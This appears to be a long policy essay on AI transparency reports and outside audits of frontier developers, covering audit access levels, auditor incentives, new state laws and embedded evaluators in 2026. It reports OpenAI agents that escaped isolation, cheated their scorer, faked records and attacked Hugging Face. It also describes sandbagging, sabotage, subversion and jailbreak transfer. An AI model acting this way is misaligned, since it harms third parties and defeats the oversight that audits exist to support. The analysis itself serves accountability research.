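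The first public dispute concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with such advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI denied this and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. A law that enforces companies' own promises is only as precise as those promises. A standards body could write the thresholds instead, but the EU's experience with high-risk systems shows that this can take years.

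### The quality of what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, its abilities and risks, and its use. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers assessed a partly different set of companies and made the indicators more demanding, so the drop exaggerates any decline in openness. Because the index rewards disclosure of any kind, a company with a weak safety test could still score well by describing it in full.

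McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in 2025. It is narrower and more useful for judging a system card. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how the model and people each performed on the test, and what they conclude.

The RNA task in the Mythos 5.1 system card is well reported by these criteria. Anthropic describes both scores, the model's time and computing budget, its eight attempts and the 57 human participants, and calls the test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". For the expert ratings, Anthropic explains what each score from 0 to 4 means but gives much less detail about who the experts were and what they tried, and the outside reviewers had to guess how many experts there were. Anthropic's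 conclusion on CB-2 rests mainly on human testing, so the most important evidence is harder to check than the RNA results. A developer can also meet every STREAM criterion with a test that has little to do with real attacks, because the standard covers reporting and not the choice of test.

Independent reviewers have found large differences between companies' system cards. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, though he complained that both companies mentioned informative tests without giving the results. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

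A longer report helps only if its tests are still informative. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's tests of how well its models could do AI research on their own had become too easy, and that the company was "going on vibes". Anthropic has since stopped running several of these tests because recent models had exceeded the highest human scores. It now relies on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of research speed. That experience may be better evidence than an easy test, but outsiders can't repeat it.

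### What publication gives away and what redaction hides

Developers have good reason to leave working jailbreaks out of a published risk assessment, along with any test questions and answers that contain dangerous instructions.

A score is much less dangerous, because someone who reads that a model got 0.58 on a virology test does not learn any virology. They might learn which company's model to try first, and a comparison of several companies' safeguards could point them to the weakest. But anyone with an account can learn much of this by questioning the models, so the advantage to attackers is probably small. Publication also warns governments and gene synthesis companies, which need time to improve their defences.

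Readers lose information even when a company only shortens its findings. According to the executive summary for Opus 5.5, the model did not improve on "several" of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Someone who read only the summary could not tell whether the model had improved on the others, or which weaknesses still supported the conclusion. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had at least stated that it held its judgement "with some uncertainty".

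Redaction can also remove the evidence for a claim while leaving the claim in place. Anthropic maintains that AI has not doubled the pace of the company's research for any sustained period. It bases this partly on internal measures in its August Risk Report, but it removed many of them from the public version as too sensitive. Publishing these figures could well reveal business secrets, but it would also help outsiders judge whether Anthropic is close to a threshold that matters to everyone else.

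California's law tries to limit such redactions. A company must describe and justify what it removes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. After an accident, an investigator could compare the full text with the published version. This discourages companies from hiding bad results, but it doesn't help people who want to know about a danger beforehand.

Third-party auditing, as proposed in 2020, could help those people. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 recommends that an assessor with access to all the unpublished evidence publish an opinion on every major model. It cites SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that has already published such an opinion on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Attackers would learn very little from an opinion like this, but the public would have to take the assessor's word for what the hidden pages contain, so it matters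 who chose the assessor, who paid, and whether the developer could edit the opinion.

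## Audits and who may carry them out, 2020 to 2026

An outside audit of a developer's safety claims is worth little if the auditor sees only what the developer chooses to show, or depends on the developer for more work. In 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* left both problems to a future task force. Researchers have since described in detail what auditors need to see, and evidence from other industries shows that it matters a great deal who pays them. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law requiring yearly audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028, and California set rules for who may offer AI audits. Developers in both states will still hire their own auditors.

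### What an auditor examines

Testing a model is only part of an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. They describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about its developer:

- The company may run other, riskier models, such as one that only its own staff use.
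- It may change the system after the audit, for instance by loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to fulfil it inside a program that chains many small steps together.
- The public service may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could get the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

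### Why testing through the public interface is not enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, auditors can only send the system inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word.
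- White-box access lets auditors see all the model's weights and internal calculations, and train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a hundred requests for help with a nerve agent. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. An auditor with black-box access can't tell these cases apart, yet only in the first would the model be harmless if someone stole its weights. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training on harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor with white-box access can run this kind of training as a test. If the model then gives good answers, it probably already had the knowledge.

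White-box access also makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. To find which of them to change to fool an image classifier, an auditor without the weights could alter one at a time and watch the output, which would take about 150,000 queries. An auditor with the weights can calculate the effect of every value at once. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't change by tiny amounts, but Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were calculated this way on an openly available model and then tried on the closed ones.

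Auditors can find failures by questioning a model, but they can't rule failures out that way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adjust its answers to flatter a user's politics. An auditor who finds no flattery may have asked the wrong questions. Showing that the model's internal calculations contain no trace of the user's politics would be much stronger evidence. But the methods for examining those calculations are still imperfect, and nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly, so white-box access doesn't guarantee a firm answer.

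Some problems are easier to find by examining the training data than by testing the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked, and tracing it to its source by questioning a chatbot would have been very difficult. Auditors also benefit from seeing the developer's own test results, because they can then focus on what the developer did not test.

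Google argued in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate view, treating black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get but seeing advantages in it. Auditors can run the same black-box test on every company's models, and the companies give away few secrets. These are good reasons to start with black-box tests, but such tests don't help with the nerve agent example, where the auditor needs to know why the model refused.

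Developers' main worry about deeper access is leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their programs on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices. They also point to financial auditors, who face penalties for revealing a client's secrets. A developer's employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly recruit them. The chip features that protect a hospital's records could also help. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that uses secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips to hide the auditor's tests from the developer and the model from the auditor. They have tried it only with small systems that no customer uses.

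### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can distinguish between outside audits of different depth. A company can say that outsiders have audited it whether the auditor spent a week with a chatbot or a year inside the company.

| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | What they can find out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
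| 1, limited | Several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities or glaring gaps in that system's safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some internals of the main systems for several months, records of tests and decisions, and interviews across the company | That the parts they sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving them | Whether the company follows its policies in the areas examined and reports its tests fairly | $1 million or more |
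| 3, high | Every model and record for several years, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Whether the company has hidden a major training run or misrepresented important facts | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous monitoring, checks on the chips themselves, and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way around the checks | Whether the company keeps its commitments even if it is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

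Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty". They call level 1 the peak of current practice and list METR's review of an Anthropic report, on the risk that the company's models would sabotage people's work, among its first examples. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be possible by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027 respectively, if significant investment began soon.

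Most outside testers had less than level 1 access at the end of 2025. They used the same interface as ordinary customers, often for only a few days. Developers sometimes changed the model during the tests, which invalidated earlier results. They also often declined to promise not to train on the testers' questions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that some other industries would not consider a level 1 review an audit, and that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for judging a frontier developer. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same evidence and disagree about whether the company had done enough. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against their failures, and could gain work from its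 recommendations. That isn't a reason to reject the levels, and the paper describes fairly openly what a cheap audit would miss.

### One safety claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that every one of its models able to break into a company's network runs with safeguards that block such requests.

At level 1, auditors might spend three weeks on the newest model. They would switch off its filters to see whether the model could break into practice networks, then switch them on again and try to get past them. If they failed, they could report that they had found no way past that model's safeguards in three weeks. They would have to rely on the company's statement that customers used the same version, and they would learn nothing about other models its staff might be running without filters.

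At level 2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. They could compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that customers were using the same model the auditors had tested. Interviews and records might reveal that a manager had waived a safeguard to meet a launch date. The auditors could then support the claim for the models they had examined, but they could easily miss a model the company had trained in secret.

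Level 3 would test whether a company's claims held for every one of its models. Auditors would have access to all the models the company disclosed, and would look for others by checking how it had used its computing power. If the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its records explained only 70, the auditors would ask whether the other 30 were idle time or work on an undisclosed model. Only tampering with the monitoring or the hardware could fool them.

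Level 4 is meant for readers who think the company would do that. The company's chips would sign statements about what they had run, and inspectors would take some apart to look for tampering. But someone with physical access to a processor can sometimes extract its signing keys, so a determined company might be able to forge the statements. Level 4 would have to wait for chips that protect their keys better.

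### Factory audits in Gujarat

Giving auditors more access won't help if they have a reason not to report problems. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure pollutants in its air and wastewater during three visits a year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet some factories paid only 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300) for a report, less than the measurements cost. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

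Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. The other factories paid about 24,000 on average.
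3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the factories that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably to avoid attention. The new arrangement reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual differences between factories, but the dirtiest factories improved the most.

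Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new arrangement. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence that the accuracy pay in the second year helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor paid a very low fee might skip the measurements altogether.

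Two features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to copy for AI. First, anyone with the right instrument can measure a pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team could repeat an auditor's test of a model, but no instrument can measure whether a model could replace a world-leading virologist, and two honest auditors may reach different conclusions. Second, Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to reduce pollution once the reports became believable. An honest report about an AI developer might change little if nobody had the power to act on it.

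### Missing audits in New York City

New York City's experience shows that a law can require audits and still leave the public unable to tell whether companies comply. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. Employers must also publish the report and notify applicants.

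The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

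For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to applicants as if they were applying for jobs. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%).

This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent the notice by email or put the report somewhere hard to find. More importantly, the law covers a tool only if its score replaces or outweighs human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it does, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

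Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

Even the published audits may rest on limited evidence. Most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

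The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (dates from DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. According to AI Audits USA, an unsigned website whose counts deserve some caution, the city examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. If the counts are right, the low number of audits in 2024 was at least partly due to companies ignoring the law.

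Laws on frontier developers avoid some of this confusion because they apply to a few large companies that a regulator can list. But if a law lets companies decide which audits to publish, readers will still see a flattering selection.

### Illinois and the missing profession

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law requires the largest AI developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they followed their own safety plans. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice already agree to outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors.

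Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have access to experience in frontier AI safety. A developer can't hire an auditor with which it shares a financial interest. The law does not create a licence, register or disciplinary board, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times by James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from more demand for such services.

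The Malackowskis doubt that anyone is yet qualified to do these audits. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written procedures and can hire technical experts, but they still have to build knowledge of frontier models into an auditing method that meets professional standards. Specialist testing groups have the expertise, but they test models and don't certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. These groups are also small, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. The two kinds of firm could work together, with one taking responsibility for the whole audit, and Illinois has given them until 2028 to arrange this.

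A more serious limitation is that an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan, much as California's SB 53 holds developers to their published frameworks. If the plan allowed staff to use a dangerous model without filters, the developer could do so and still pass the audit.

### California's registered auditors and licensed verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that address the qualifications of AI auditors but do not make audits compulsory. Mondaq describes them as the first American rules on who may audit AI.

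Under California's AB 1405, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out audits of compliance with the state's AI laws from 1 January 2029. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. Each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, and end with a signed statement. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register.

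SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status for "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to use them, but if someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It is unclear how much an audit will protect developers in court.

These rules should exclude some unqualified auditors and make the rest easier to compare. They do less to prevent what happened in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certification and could lose it, but filed false reports because the factories they audited chose and paid them.

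On 18 September Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year. The state must publish the requirements for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the auditors' register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also made recommendations from the state and a group of national experts due by 16 November 2026, on four questions:

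- whether verifiers should work on site at frontier developers;
- whether they should check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- whether frontier models should have a "kill switch" that the government has verified;
- whether developers should have to report more incidents, including those in which they lose control of a model.

The second proposal would tie audits more closely to the published documents that SB 53 already requires. Depending on its wording, it could also let a verifier say that a framework was too weak, which an auditor in Illinois is not required to do.

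### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require an independent organisation to determine whether a developer's safety measures are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

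The bill would require more of auditors than Illinois does. They would need a view on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and standards bodies have so far avoided setting such limits even for hiring software. If Congress doesn't set the limit, auditors or the companies that hire them may set it. In September 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote, but the bill had not had one by early October.

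### The case for licensed private verifiers

California's voluntary status resembles a proposal that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has argued for a similar scheme. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private organisations to check whether developers achieved them. Developers that joined would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients fell short of the standards could lose its licence.

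One attraction is that officials wouldn't have to write detailed tests that soon went out of date, and verifiers would compete to develop better ones. Freedman also hopes that this would protect technical findings from political influence. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and because relying on private firms would avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

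The economist Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks verifiers would compete to please developers. He compares them with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid the agencies to rate the bundles. An agency employee who thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating risked losing the bank's business to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. In the meantime, a strict agency would have lost most of its business.

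Scholl argues that some buyers of AI would see light supervision as an advantage, because many of the people at risk from a dangerous model neither make nor use it. People who buy a building, by contrast, want it to be fireproof, so they have reason to insist on strict verifiers. Scholl also doubts that fear for their reputation would keep verifiers honest. Enron's accountants lost their customers after its collapse, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

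The comparison is inexact. In the Hadfield and Clark version, verifiers could themselves punish developers, and a court in California may give a sloppy audit little weight. But verifiers would still depend on the companies they could punish. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, said evaluators had told her that they were careful about what they said so that companies would invite them back.

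### Who could pay the auditors

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, accepts the comparison with credit ratings and proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Brundage and colleagues mention several other possible payers, including insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't recommend any one model because there is little evidence, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

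The amounts are small for a large developer. A 0.01% levy on annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $5 million, about what Brundage and colleagues think a year of auditing at level 3 or 4 might cost.

If developers could still choose which auditors a shared fund paid, an auditor who wanted the next contract would have the same reason to be lenient. Somebody else would also have to assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that was supposed to make verifiers improve their methods, since a better verifier would get no more work than a bad one.

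The second year in Gujarat suggests a partial answer. Auditors couldn't compete for factories, but the accurate ones earned 50% more than the least accurate. A fund for AI audits could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests and reward the auditors whose results it reproduced. This would work best for capability tests with clear scores. For judgements about a company's management or the danger of a new model, the second team could at least check whether the evidence supported the conclusion. This scheme would need more qualified people than the field has now.

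More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators suggested less drastic changes in a letter in September 2026. They asked developers to let several outside groups examine their models with the same access as their own safety staff, and to give those groups full control over what they publish. Having several groups would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result by dropping one of them, though the developer could still refuse to invite any of them back.

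Compulsory audits would remove that option. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits done for show.

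## Outside evaluators inside the companies, July to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both let outside evaluators into their offices in 2026, though Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028. OpenAI let them in first, after its AI agents attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to test how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. From 11 to 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack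 on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

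The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then traced 100 random messages back to their senders and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

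Three people could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours per million. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model.

The reading agents made serious mistakes. They left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have detected any.

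The investigators still established that the agents had cooperated on a large scale, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

The investigation covered only seven questions about what the agents did and why. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response, how the agents' behaviour arose in training, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards as early as May and compromised some of its own systems after 13 July, but the agreed scope excluded these events too.

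The day before the agreement, METR had said that a full investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR said that, apart from the cases it marked, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It stood by those conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and editing choices. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had this worry.

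### METR's earlier reviews

METR had been checking developers' risk assessments since 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. The reviewers had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of their questions in good faith, and they thought a dishonest developer could have manipulated the process.

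In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the full text, so it could also judge whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were good. In May METR assessed what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about the danger of AI automating research. METR published both its original review and a second one that accounted for Anthropic's planned revisions.

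OpenAI had kept more control when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then decided which non-public information it could disclose. Such approval makes it hard for readers to know what an evaluator would have written without it.

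### The pledges, the Forum's conditions and the White House Accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

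Neither pledge settled what an evaluator could see or publish. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
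2. Each company lets in several organisations with different expertise, and allows them to say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their access and the terms they work under. They can talk directly to the company's board and can publish after a time-limited redaction process.
4. Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on their funding even after publishing them.
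5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Although it supported a shared fund, Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for now.

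Accenture does not appear to meet the Forum's first condition. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. A harsh report on Claude could therefore harm Accenture's sales. Accenture may still be useful for finding faults, but it would be a poor choice as the only judge of whether Claude is safe.

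On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Companies joined voluntarily, and no court can enforce it. Its commitment to outside assessment is vaguer than Altman's promise, because a company could hire an auditor without giving them the access an employee has.

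### Anthropic's terms for METR

The companies then had to negotiate the details. Both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, a person familiar with them told Reuters.

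On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

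According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong reason. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The worry about leaks has some basis, since METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models.

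Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Only METR has these terms, the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Outside reviewers had asked for an independent opinion on the risks in that chapter, so a veto over publication matters more than it might seem from the narrow scope of the work.

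METR pays for its own part and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding policy does not fully answer them, because personal ties can influence people without payment. Letting in evaluators from other backgrounds, as the Forum recommends, would help more.

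Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks, he said, have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure.

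### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with its own questions and terms:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about "subversion", in which a model works against its developers' attempts to align or control it. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use inside OpenAI, and whether the model's reasoning would give it away.
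- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It will also look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
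- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

OpenAI promised the assessors "deep access", which could include source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor gets only the access that it and OpenAI agree it needs to answer its questions.

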